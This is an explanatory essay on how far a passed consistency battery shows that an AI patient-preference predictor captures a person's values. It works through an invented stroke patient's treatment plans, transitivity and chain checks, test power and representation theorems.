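# How much a passed consistency test shows about a person's values

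## Predicted judgements, consistency batteries and value profiles

Preference prediction means working out what a particular person would choose on a question they have not answered. In medicine, when a patient loses the capacity to decide, a relative often decides instead, and under the standard of *substituted judgment* the relative tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. Most people leave no advance directive (a written statement of the treatment they would want), according to the scoping review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, so the relative may have little evidence of what the patient would want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers adapt a large language model (an AI system that generates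 text) to the patient's own writings and records, so that it could predict that patient's treatment choices.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give four reasons why such predictions are hard to check. There may be no record of what the patient thought about the question. Nobody can confirm the answer with a patient who lacks capacity. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask afterwards either. And a patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before the illness, which may have changed them.

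A tester can still ask the AI system many related questions and check whether its answers fit together, without any input from the patient. Concluding from a good result that the system has captured what the patient values requires two separate inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Ana and her predictor

Ana is an invented patient. A stroke has left her unconscious, she wrote no advance directive, and her doctors can offer three treatment plans. They score each plan on two attributes, length of life and independence. One point of length equals six months of expected life. Independence runs from 0 (constant nursing care) to 10 (Ana does everything for herself).

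| Plan | Length of life | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| A: intensive hospital treatment | 9 | 2 |
| B: milder treatment with home visits | 6 | 7 |
| C: care at home, no further treatment | 2 | 8 |

Real studies use choices much like these. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues (2025) asked 333 Dutch people aged 50 and over to choose between pairs of hypothetical treatments that differed in life extension, independence, pain, memory complaints and cost to society.

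A *considered judgement* is the judgement a person would make on a question given adequate information and reflection. Ana's considered judgement on Plans A and B is the choice she would make if she were awake, understood both prognoses and had taken her time. It may differ from an offhand remark she once made at dinner. The *predictor* is an AI system that predicts a particular person's considered judgements. Suppose developers have adapted one to Ana's letters and medical records, and it ranks B first, C second and A last.

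*Fidelity* is agreement between the predictions and this person's actual considered judgements. If Ana would have put Plan A first and the predictor did not, its fidelity on that question is poor, however sensible its ranking looks. When the person is available, researchers can measure something close to fidelity. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models some of an annotator's past judgements and scored their predictions against 60 further answers from the same annotator, rather than against the crowd's answers. Those were ordinary working answers, which may fall short of considered judgements.

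A *value profile* is a full specification of what a person cares about and how much each thing counts against the others. Ana's simplest profile has two weights, one for length and one for independence. If a point of independence counts twice as much as a point of length, Plan A is worth 9 + 2 × 2 = 13, Plan B is worth 6 + 2 × 7 = 20 and Plan C is worth 2 + 2 × 8 = 18, which reproduces the predictor's ranking. Ana's real profile would have to cover pain, memory, her family and much else, and nobody can infer it from what patients in general want. In the UK survey *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions*, 44% of the 884 respondents who traded outcomes off against one another put keeping alive first, and 33% put maintaining independence first.

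A *consistency battery* is a set of related questions whose predicted answers must together satisfy stated rules. In a very small one, the questions are whether Ana would choose A or B, B or C, and A or C, and the three predicted answers must form a ranking.

### The main kinds of check

The simplest check swaps the order of the options in a question. The tester asks whether Ana would favour Plan A or Plan B, then asks again with Plan B named first. The order carries no information about the plans, so the predicted choice should stay the same. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this property commutativity and distinguishes it from negation invariance, which concerns the opposite question. If Ana would favour B, then A must be the answer when the tester asks which plan she would favour less.

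Language models have failed this check. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, repeatedly asked five models which of two violations was morally worse, then repeated the questions with the options swapped. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, the swap alone changed the resulting ranking of moral principles or changed where the answers failed to form one. The models were making their own moral choices, not predicting a person's. If Ana's predictor had the same weakness, her treatment would depend on which plan a doctor typed first.

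Another check is to reword the question. "Would Ana rather have home visits and milder treatment than intensive treatment in hospital?" should get the same answer as "Given the choice, would Ana pass over intensive hospital treatment for a milder course with visits at home?" The tester must make sure the two versions mean the same thing. If one version says "aggressive" instead of "intensive", a different answer may be a reasonable response to the new description.

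*Transitivity* involves three options. If Ana would favour B over C and C over A, she should favour B over A. A predictor that puts A over B has produced a cycle, and no set of scores for the three plans can match its answers. A single triple is a weak test because six of the eight possible answer patterns for three yes-or-no comparisons are proper rankings, so a predictor that tossed a coin each time would pass three times in four. With five plans and all ten comparisons, it would pass about 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a test that examines only three options at a time can miss a cycle through four, which happens when the tester has not asked about every pair.

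Transitivity concerns only which option ranks higher. A stricter check also tests the size of the differences, by comparing the gap between two options with the sum of the gaps along a chain that connects them. The tester asks how many points of length the doctors would have to add to Plan A to make Ana indifferent between it and Plan C. With independence at double weight, the answer is 5. Plan C would need 2 points to match Plan B, so Plan A should need 7 to match Plan B. If the predictor's answer to that direct question is 10, the three figures cannot all come from one set of values of this form.

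Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this check in dollars. They gave six language models a written description of a person's tastes and asked what price change would make that person indifferent between two flights, apartments or hotel rooms. The direct figure and the sum along the chain differed by more than chance would explain in 6.2% of comparisons for the most consistent model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and in 68.8% for the least consistent, Claude Opus 4.8. The two methods clearly favoured opposite options in at most 4.2% of comparisons for any model, so a battery that checked only which option was preferred would have missed most of the inconsistencies.

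Survey researchers run comparable checks on people. The tutorial *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* describes repeating a choice later in the questionnaire and including an option that is better in every respect. To pass the second check, Ana would have to prefer a plan with 9 points of length and 7 of independence to both A and B. The tutorial adds that answering a repeated question differently does not violate random utility theory, the usual model in this field, which lets a person's choices vary around stable values.

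Since answers vary, a tester also needs a rule for how much mismatch still counts as a pass. For forecasts, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures mismatch by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent probabilities, and counts a check as failed when that figure reaches 0.01. Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each question before comparing. Averaging over repeats of one question removes noise, but averaging over different questions can create an order that the separate answers lack. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices across severity levels and presentation orders, the pooled choices of four of the five models were transitive, but the resulting rankings matched none of the individual sets.

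### Testing without an answer key

The reasoning behind these batteries comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). The paper proposes a way to evaluate systems whose answers people cannot check, either because the system outperforms people or because the truth lies in the future or is disputed. It tests relations between answers instead of whether any one answer is correct. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, the two forecasts cannot both be right, and the tester knows this before the tournament starts.

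In the general form of the test, the tester has a system *f* and some questions x₁, x₂ and so on. Each question has a true answer that nobody knows. Under a consistency rule, whenever a relation P holds among the questions, a relation Q must hold among the true answers. The tester picks questions that satisfy P and checks whether the system's outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), … satisfy Q. In Ana's case, the true answers are her considered judgements. P might be "these two questions name the same plans in opposite order", and Q might be "both answers pick the same plan".

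Because the truths satisfy Q, outputs that break Q must include at least one error. The tester cannot tell which output is wrong. If the predictor puts B over C, C over A and A over B, any of the three could be the mistake. A pass is much weaker evidence, because outputs that satisfy Q may be true or may be errors that happen to fit together. Adding more rules of the same sort removes only the errors that conflict with one another.

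Fluri and colleagues found consistency violations even in very strong systems. Leela Chess Zero plays chess at a superhuman level, yet its estimate of the winning chances moved by as much as 69% when they rotated or mirrored a position in ways that leave the game unchanged. They also asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but approved it after they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

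A failed consistency check proves a predictor wrong only if the rule it tests is correct. The rule that the order of two plans should not matter is hard to dispute. For transitivity, a cycle in the predictions counts as a mistake about Ana only if her own considered judgements are transitive. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* gives this some support, since its participants seldom violated transitivity when they valued states of health, though they were students and judged only a few states. The chain check makes a stronger assumption, that an extra point of length is worth the same wherever the doctors add it. The evidence for this is less favourable. In the results of Hanewinkel and colleagues, raising life expectancy from six months to two years added 0.46 to a treatment's estimated value, while raising it from six months to five years added only 0.17, which they could not distinguish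 from zero. If every year had counted equally, the second increase would have added three times as much as the first. A predictor could therefore fail the chain check because it predicted Ana's judgements correctly.

The value of a run of passes depends partly on how hard the tester looked for failures. For one chess check, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures when an algorithm searched for troublesome positions as when they drew positions at random. Success on one rule also may not carry over to another. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large rewording errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training had a similarly uneven effect in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), where training a small language model to forecast cut its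 violations on one kind of check by 75% but made its negation consistency worse.

### From predictions to judgements, and from judgements to values

Suppose Ana's predictor has passed a long and demanding battery. People often take such a pass to justify two inferences, either of which can fail while the other holds. The first is that the predictions match Ana's considered judgements, because they are consistent with each other. The second is that her judgements reveal her values, for example that she cares about independence twice as much as about length because she would rank the plans B, C, A.

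The first inference fails alone if the coherent answers belong to someone else. Hanewinkel and colleagues found that about 22% of their respondents put life expectancy first and about 78% put independence first. A predictor that gave every patient the larger group's weights would pass all the checks described above, since fixed weights always yield coherent answers. But Ana may belong to the smaller group, with length of life counting double for her. Plan A would then be worth 20 points to her, Plan B 19 and Plan C 12, and the predictor would have ranked her favourite last. The second inference would still hold, because Ana's own judgements would express her values if anyone could hear them.

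Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, explains how this could happen in practice. When a patient's letters and messages contain nothing relevant to a decision, a language model adapted to them still produces an answer, drawing on patterns from the general population. It may even write that answer in the patient's style. Marchegiani therefore distinguishes a prediction's accuracy from its grounding in the patient's own evidence, and a consistency battery measures neither. Ford and colleagues likewise acknowledge that consistency, which their own test measures, is necessary under the model of values they assume but not sufficient for fidelity.

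The second inference can fail even when every prediction is right. Suppose Ana wakes, reflects and confirms the ranking B, C, A. Her judgements may still misrepresent what she cares about. Earp and colleagues observe that people who plan their future care can feel pressure to present a socially desirable version of themselves, for instance by stressing family and playing down personal freedom. Reflection may not remove such a habit, and a perfectly accurate predictor would reproduce it.

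Even if her judgements are undistorted, they may fit more than one value profile. The ranking B, C, A follows whether independence counts twice or three times as much as length. Triple weight gives Plans B, C and A 27, 26 and 15 points. The doctors would not notice the difference between the two profiles until they had a new plan to offer. A fourth plan with 1 point for length and 9 for independence would score 19 under double weight, just behind Plan B at 20. Under triple weight it would score 28, one point ahead of Plan B.

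## What a passed battery proves

A pass is evidence against the predictors that would have failed, but it doesn't help a tester choose between predictors that would all have passed. To judge a pass, the tester therefore needs to know how easily a bad predictor could have passed and which value profiles would have led to the same verdict.

With two more plans, Ana's case is large enough to show this. Plan D is the fourth plan described earlier, with 1 point for length of life and 9 for independence. Plan E is a short hospital stay followed by rehabilitation, with 7 points for length of life and 4 for independence.

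### Whether the battery could have failed

Comparisons between pairs of plans can conflict only if the pairs form a loop. Suppose the tester asks which plan Ana would favour between A and B, between B and C, and between D and E. All eight possible sets of answers pass, because no answer limits the others. The pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E can't produce a conflict either. Adding A–E closes a loop, but only two of the 32 possible sets of answers are inconsistent, so a predictor that tossed a coin for each answer would pass 94% of the time.

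The battery becomes harder to pass when the tester asks about every pair. *Extracting preference relations from data* (de Chiusole, Stefanutti and Brancaccio, 2025) explains that *n* options form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which allow 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) answer patterns. Five plans therefore form ten pairs and 1,024 patterns. Each transitive pattern corresponds to one strict ranking, and five plans can be ranked in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so 120 of the 1,024 patterns are transitive. This is 11.7%, the figure given earlier as about 12% for a coin-tossing predictor.

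| Plans | Pairs | Answer patterns | Transitive patterns | Chance of a random pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

Biologists use the top row when they test animals. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* offered female fish three males in pairs, and counted the choices as transitive only if transitive orders occurred more often than six times in eight.

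Economists call the chance that a test catches a bad chooser its *power*. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, measured it as the probability that someone who spent money at random would fail. Suppose Ana has 12 tokens a week to divide between hours of home help and sessions of physiotherapy. In week one, an hour costs one token and a session costs two. In week two, the prices swap. If the predictor answers "2 hours and 5 sessions" for week one and "5 hours and 2 sessions" for week two, its answers contradict each other, because each week Ana would be turning down the mix she chose in the other week, even though it would cost only 9 tokens. If she split her tokens at random, the mix she bought in one week would be affordable in the other one time in three. The test catches a contradiction only when this is true of both weeks' mixes, which happens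 one time in nine, so its power is about 11%.

The power can drop to zero with different budgets. If the prices stay the same and only the number of tokens changes, no pair of answers that spends all the tokens can fail the test. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) use a design like this as their example of an uninformative experiment in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*.

Andreoni and colleagues also applied Bronars' measure to two real experiments. In one, participants divided money between themselves and a partner. Random choosers would have failed the consistency test 75% of the time, while 9% of participants failed it. In the other, participants chose between larger prizes and better odds of winning. Random choosers would have failed 91% of the time, while 44% of participants failed.

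The economist Reinhard Selten proposed combining the two figures by subtracting the proportion of all possible answers that would pass from the proportion of people who pass. The money-sharing experiment scores 91 − 25 = 66 points and the gambling experiment 56 − 9 = 47. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, used this measure because a pass can mean either that the theory succeeded or that its conditions are so weak that almost anything satisfies them. For a single predictor, a pass on all ten pairs scores 0.88, a pass on one triple scores 0.25, and a pass on A–B, B–C and D–E scores zero.

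Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, treat random behaviour as the hypothesis the data must reject. The usual standard allows a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly rejecting random behaviour. By that standard, a single pass on Ana's ten pairs would not be enough to rule out coin-tossing, but a pass on six plans, which make fifteen pairs, would be.

Few real predictors answer at random, however. Andreoni and colleagues object that random choice poorly represents the mistakes people might make, and they suggest building artificial participants from the choices of real ones. A tester could do the same with the predictor's answers for different patients. Suppose it ranks three plans A, B, C for one patient, B, C, A for another and C, A, B for a third. If an artificial patient's answer for each pair of plans is taken from one of these three patients, chosen at random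 each time, the answers will form a cycle one time in three. If the predictor ranks the plans identically for everyone, the artificial patient never has a cycle, and by this measure the battery has no power.

One can also ask how large a departure from coherent choice the battery could have missed. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, assume that a small change in prices or income can change a person's choices only by a limited amount, and that the tester draws the budgets at random. With enough observations, any pattern of choice that fits the data must then be close, on average, to the person's real pattern, including on budgets the tester did not try. But the number of observations that guarantees this grows quickly as the departure to be detected shrinks. With two goods, halving that departure multiplies the leading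 term in their formula by about 32. They present this as a result about what testers could learn in principle, because the limit on how fast choices change may be hard to know in practice. In Ana's case, the choices would be the predictor's, so even unlimited observations would only describe the predictor more accurately, without showing that it resembles her.

A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so testers often apply the rules to probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave 20 language models sets of five gambles, asked about every pair in both orders, and found substantial violations in many of the models. Under their basic rule, a model that picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, must pick X over Z at least half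 the time. Two further versions replace "half" with 75% and 90%. A fourth rule requires only that the answers could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, with the model using different rankings on different occasions.

Whether a predictor passes can depend on which rule is used. Suppose Ana's predictor favours B over C, C over A and A over B, each 60% of the time. It breaks the basic rule but satisfies the other three. The 75% and 90% versions don't apply, because none of its probabilities is high enough. A predictor that picked each plan exactly half the time would satisfy all four rules. Passing the mixture rule does not show that there is one stable ranking. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied that rule to people who chose repeatedly between all ten pairs of five items, and found preferences that shifted but remained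 transitive.

### What the representation theorems establish

When judgements obey certain rules, some utility function, an assignment of numbers to the options, reproduces them. Theorems that prove this are called representation theorems, and people often cite them as the reason consistency matters. Most have two parts. The existence part states that at least one utility function fits the judgements. The uniqueness part states how much two fitting functions can differ, and it usually assumes far more judgements than a battery contains.

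| Theorem | Judgements it covers | What remains free with complete data | What a finite battery lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debreu | Rankings of options | Everything except the order | Comparisons with options outside the battery |
| Afriat | Choices from a finite set of budgets | The theorem makes no uniqueness claim | Choices from all the other budgets |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Rankings of lotteries with known probabilities | The scale and zero point | Exact points of indifference |
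| Savage | Rankings of actions with uncertain results | The scale and zero point of utility | Comparisons of all possible actions |

By Gérard Debreu's 1954 theorem, some utility function puts a finite list of plans in the same order as Ana does if she can compare every pair and her comparisons are transitive. When plans can vary continuously, the theorem also requires that very small changes to a plan do not make her ranking jump. Any other numbers in the same order fit her ranking equally well. If she ranks the plans B, C, A, the scores 3, 2 and 1 fit, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Plan C is halfway between the other two on the first set of scores but barely better than the worst on the second.

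A ten-pair battery supplies complete data for Debreu's theorem, but only for the five plans in it. A sixth plan could take any of six places in the ranking. If length and independence both ran from 0 to 10 in whole points, there would be 121 possible plans and 7,260 pairs to ask about. The tester could ask fewer questions by assuming that the answers are transitive, but then the battery would no longer test transitivity.

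Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to a finite number of choices from budgets, which is the kind of data testers actually have. It uses a rule called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Each choice counts as evidence that Ana likes the chosen mix at least as much as every other mix she could have afforded, and strictly more than any that would have cost less. Her choices break the rule if a chain of this evidence implies that she likes mix X at least as much as mix Y, while another choice implies that she likes Y strictly more than X. If her choices obey the rule, some utility function fits them, and if they break it, no utility function in which more of everything is better can fit them.

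Many different utility functions can fit the same passing answers. Suppose the predictor answers "6 hours and 3 sessions" for week one of the token test and "3 hours and 6 sessions" for week two. Each mix would have cost 15 tokens in the other week, so the answers pass. They fit a function that multiplies hours by sessions. They also fit a second function, which scores each kind of support as 18 times its amount minus the square of its amount, then adds the two scores. But the functions disagree if Ana has to choose between seven sessions with no home help and one hour with one session. The first function scores these options 0 and 1, so she should take one of each. The second scores them 77 and 34, so she should take the seven sessions. Economists have methods that work from a person's demand across all prices and incomes, but as Gauthier and colleagues note, those methods assume infinite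 data.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem adds risk. It assumes that Ana can rank all lotteries over the plans, such as a 70% chance of Plan B and a 30% chance of Plan A. Her ranking must be transitive and free of jumps. It must also satisfy *independence*, meaning that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which she prefers. If her ranking meets these conditions, she ranks lotteries by their average utility, and any two utility functions that represent her preferences this way differ only in scale and zero point, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Once the tester sets Plan B at 1 and Plan A at 0, the only possible value for Plan C is the chance of getting B rather than A that would make Ana indifferent between the lottery and Plan C for certain.

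This is much more information than a ranking contains. If Ana ranks lotteries by their average score, counting independence double gives the three plans scores of 20, 18 and 13, which puts Plan C at 5/7, or about 0.71. Counting it triple puts Plan C at 11/12, or about 0.92. Both profiles give the same ranking of the plans, but Ana would prefer a lottery with an 80% chance of B to Plan C only under the first. The theorem fixes the value of Plan C only if the tester knows the exact point of indifference. Suppose the battery shows that Ana prefers Plan C to a lottery with a 60% chance of B, but not to one with a 95% chance. The value of Plan C could then lie anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95, so both profiles pass.

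*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that defends utility theory, also describes coherent choices that don't reveal a person's exact values. A hospital administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and there are no options in between. His decisions are coherent, but they fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000.

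Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from a ranking of actions whose results depend on facts the person is unsure of, such as whether Ana will have another stroke, rather than on known probabilities. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it yields a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point, provided the value of a result does not depend on which facts hold. The theorem requires that Ana rank every possible action, including artificial ones, and that events can be divided into ever smaller parts.

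A finite battery can't fully separate a person's beliefs from their values. Suppose Ana would turn down an operation in favour of Plan B. If a successful operation is worth 10 to her, a failed one 0 and Plan B 6, she must think the chance of success is at most 60%. If Plan B is worth only 3, she must think it is at most 30%. Her answer could therefore come from liking Plan B or from distrusting surgeons.

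### A pass excludes no coherent ranking

All 120 strict rankings of Ana's five plans pass the ten-pair battery. A pass rules out the 904 answer patterns that contain a cycle, but none of the rankings. If a tester tells the doctors only that the predictor passed, the doctors learn nothing about the order of Ana's preferences.

Two of those rankings belong to patients from the earlier examples. The patient who counts independence double ranks the plans B, D, C, E, A, and the patient who counts length double ranks them A, B, E, C, D. Both pass, though they give opposite answers to seven of the ten questions. Even a predictor that gets every answer about Ana wrong passes, because reversing a ranking produces another ranking. It would do equally well if the tester swapped the order of the options or reworded the questions.

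Adding a rule about what people value, that more life and more independence are better, excludes none of the 120 rankings of the five plans. The rule would catch a predictor that ranked a plan below one that was worse on both attributes, but none of the five plans is worse than another on both. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses pizza toppings to make the general point that coherence alone gives no reason to prefer one consistent ordering to another. Three toppings have six such orderings, and any of them keeps a person from paying for a series of trades that ends with the topping they started with.

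Suppose that Ana has a complete ranking to report. Before the test, a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor reports Ana's ranking, a 30% chance that it reports a typical patient's, which differs from hers, and a 20% chance that it answers at random. The first two kinds of predictor always pass, and the third passes 11.7% of the time. After a pass, the chances become about 61%, 36% and 3%. The doctor now has good reason to stop worrying about random answers, but Ana's ranking is still exactly five-thirds as likely as the typical patient's, as it was before the test.

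Buchanan and Foster's experiments show that real language models can be coherent and still disagree. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different risks and average returns. The models scored at or near the maximum on transitivity, although moving an option to a different position could change how strongly they favoured it. All twelve avoided risk, but to different degrees, so two models could choose different investments from the same menu.

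Their utility formula shows why a transitivity check cannot detect this. It subtracts a penalty for risk from the average return, and a single number, β, sets the size of the penalty. A model might choose between an investment with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with an average return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. With returns written as decimals, it picks the riskier investment if β is below about 1.67 and the safer one if β is above that. Its choices are transitive at every value of β. Buchanan and Foster also retrained one model to follow values of β they had chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched those targets. A developer could therefore give a predictor a coherent attitude to risk that did not come from any patient.

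The content of the answers can rule out possible rankings, which the verdict alone cannot do. If Ana really would favour Plan B over Plan C, that excludes 60 of the 120 rankings, and all ten answers together leave only one. But these exclusions are sound only if the answers are the ones Ana would give. If the predictor took "B over C" from a typical patient, the 60 rankings that the tester crosses out may include hers. A tester who wants to use the answers this way needs evidence of their fidelity, which the pass does not provide.

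### A demanding battery in practice

The audit by Ford and colleagues, whose chain check came up earlier, is a much harder test than ten comparisons. They wrote nine short descriptions of a person's tastes, three each for flights, apartments and hotels. One describes a traveller who mainly wants a low fare. They asked six models 240 questions about indifference between two priced offers and 60 about the most the person would pay for a single item. Each model answered every question in 15 separate calls, for a total of 4,500 answers per model.

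If a model's answers are consistent, we can assign every item a dollar value so that the values and the listed prices together reproduce the average answer to every question. Suppose those values are $300 for one hotel room and $420 for another, and the hotels charge $250 and $400. The first room is then worth $50 more than its price, and the second $20 more. If researchers ask how much the second room's price must change to make the two offers equally good, the model should answer that it must fall by $30.

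Ford and colleagues used two local tests of this and one overall test. One local test is the chain check. The other compares a model's direct answer about two offers with the values it gave each item separately, as in the hotel example. The models did worse on the second. Depending on the model, the two results differed by more than chance would explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, they clearly pointed to opposite offers, so a booking system that relied on separate valuations would have picked a different offer from one that relied on direct comparisons.

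The overall test finds the set of dollar values that best fits all the average answers about one person and measures the remaining error. Some error is inevitable because the answers vary from call to call. To estimate how much, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations of a model that really had the best-fitting values and whose answers varied by the same amount. A model failed if its actual error was larger than almost all the simulated errors. With nine descriptions to test, they set the failure threshold at a probability of 0.0056 for each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm for a model below 5%.

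This battery could have failed, because the researchers had more answers to fit than values they could adjust. For each flight description, they had 38 average answers and 19 adjustable dollar values, and the hotel descriptions had 23 answers and three values. If there had been as many adjustable values as independent answers, a perfect fit would have been guaranteed, as with the pairs A–B, B–C and D–E.

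No model passed for all nine descriptions. Five models failed on every one, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four. For flights and apartments, the average error left after the best fit was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the typical price. For hotels, it was between 18.9% and 44.9%, but Ford and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison because the hotel questions had a different structure.

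Qwen's five passes show how a model can pass despite large errors when a test has low power. On the description of a tenant who wants a low rent, Qwen passed with an error of $67, while Claude Opus 4.8 failed with an error of $28. Both models answered each question 15 times, so Qwen's answers probably varied more from call to call, which made a large error compatible with chance. Qwen also had the largest average error of the six models for flights and for hotels. More calls would reduce the error from random variation but not the error from real inconsistency, so they could show whether Qwen was inconsistent or merely erratic.

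Even a perfect pass would not have shown whether the model's values matched the person's. This audit determines values more precisely than most batteries, because the questions about single items fix the zero point and the listed prices fix the scale. If a model's answers had fitted perfectly, they would have implied exactly one dollar value for each item in the test. But a model that overstated what the person would pay for every item by $100 would have fitted just as well, since the extra $100 cancels out whenever two items are compared. Ford and colleagues add that their design, which used no human data, could not detect values that the person would not endorse. As a next step, they propose asking the same questions of the people whose preferences the descriptions express.

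## Measuring how many value profiles still fit

Suppose now that the predictor has perfect fidelity, so it answers exactly as Ana would. Its answers then carry information about her values, and a tester can calculate how much.

The *model class* is the set of value profiles that the tester considers possible before asking anything, based on stated assumptions about what form a person's values can take. Each answer removes the profiles that would have led to a different answer, and the profiles that remain form the *identified set*. If they all favour the same plan, the doctors can choose it without knowing which profile is Ana's.

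### Counting rankings

Ana's five plans can be strictly ranked in 120 ways. These rankings form a simple model class, since using them requires no assumptions about why she ranks the plans as she does. Suppose she ranks B above C, C above A, and D above E. B, C and A can appear in six relative orders, each in 20 of the 120 rankings, so her first two answers leave 20 rankings. Half of those put D above E, so her third answer leaves ten.

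Plan B comes first in six of the ten rankings and Plan D in the other four. If the hospital can offer only A, B and C, the doctors should choose B. If it can also offer D, they can't tell from Ana's answers whether she would favour B or D. The six-to-four split doesn't make B 60% likely to be her favourite, because nothing in her answers shows that the ten rankings are equally likely.

The tester might also assume that Ana adds up length and independence with fixed weights, as in the earlier examples. Only three of the ten rankings are then possible: D, B, C, E, A; B, D, C, E, A; and B, D, E, C, A. Any ranking with C above D is impossible, for example, because C beats D only if length counts for more than independence, and C beats A only if length counts for less. The assumption about weights rules out the other seven rankings without any further answers from Ana.

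### Narrowing down a weight

With fixed weights, the tester can describe Ana's values with one number. Let *w* be the share of the weight on length, so a plan is worth *w* × length + (1 − *w*) × independence. If independence counts twice as much as length, *w* = 1/3.

Set aside the three answers above, and suppose instead that the tester has asked about two different pairs of plans. Written as (length, independence), Ana's answers are:

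- She prefers (10, 2) to (6, 5). This means 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) is greater than 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*), so *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.429.
- She prefers (3, 8) to (7, 4). This means 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) is greater than 7*w* + 4(1 − *w*), so *w* is below 0.5.

Ana would give up three points of independence, but not four, to gain four points of length (two years of life). The identified set is every *w* between 0.429 and 0.5. This excludes the double weight on independence used earlier, so she cares relatively more about length in this version of the example.

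The doctors now have to choose between (5, 5) and (9, 1), a pair the tester never asked about. Choosing (9, 1) again means gaining four points of length and losing four of independence, and (5, 5) scores higher at every surviving *w*. Ana's answers don't settle the choice between (8, 3) and (4, 6.4). Choosing (8, 3) gains four points of length and loses 3.4 of independence, which is more than the loss Ana would accept for that gain and less than the loss she would refuse. The two plans tie at *w* = 3.4/7.4, or about 0.459, and weights on either side of the tie fit everything Ana has said. At *w* = 0.45, (4, 6.4) wins by 5.32 to 5.25, while at *w* = 0.48, (8, 3) wins by 5.40 to 5.25.

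The same calculation works for any pair of plans. If one plan offers *a* more points of length and *b* fewer points of independence than another, the first plan is better when *w* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). Ana's two answers leave the choice open only if this threshold falls between 0.429 and 0.5. Among the 121 plans with whole-number scores, 3,025 pairs involve a trade-off between length and independence. Her answers settle 2,902 of these pairs and leave 123 open.

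### How much the assumed form contributes

Two answers could settle so many choices only because of the assumption that the weights are fixed. Under fixed weights, giving up four points of independence for four of length changes the total value by the same amount from any starting point, so Ana's refusal to move from (3, 8) to (7, 4) implies that she would also refuse to move from (5, 5) to (9, 1).

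Without this assumption, the formula has another term, *k* × length × independence, where *k* may be nonzero. If *k* is negative, an extra point of length is worth less to Ana when she has more independence. The table shows three profiles that fit her two answers.

| Plan | *w* = 0.45, *k* = 0 | *w* = 0.4, *k* = −0.1 | *w* = 0.45, *k* = −0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2), chosen | 5.60 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
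| (6, 5), rejected | 5.45 | 2.40 | 4.55 |
| (3, 8), chosen | 5.75 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| (7, 4), rejected | 5.35 | 2.40 | 4.51 |
| (5, 5), new | 5.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 |
| (9, 1), new | 4.60 | 3.30 | 4.33 |

The first profile ranks (5, 5) ahead of (9, 1), and the other two reverse that order. A tester could fairly object to the profile with *k* = −0.1, because it makes extra life a disadvantage whenever independence is above 4. For example, it scores (4, 8) at 3.2 and (3, 8) at 3.6. But under the profile with *k* = −0.03, more length and more independence are always better for scores from 0 to 10, and (9, 1) still ranks ahead of (5, 5). The choice between the two looked settled only because the tester had assumed additivity, meaning that the two attributes contribute separately to the total.

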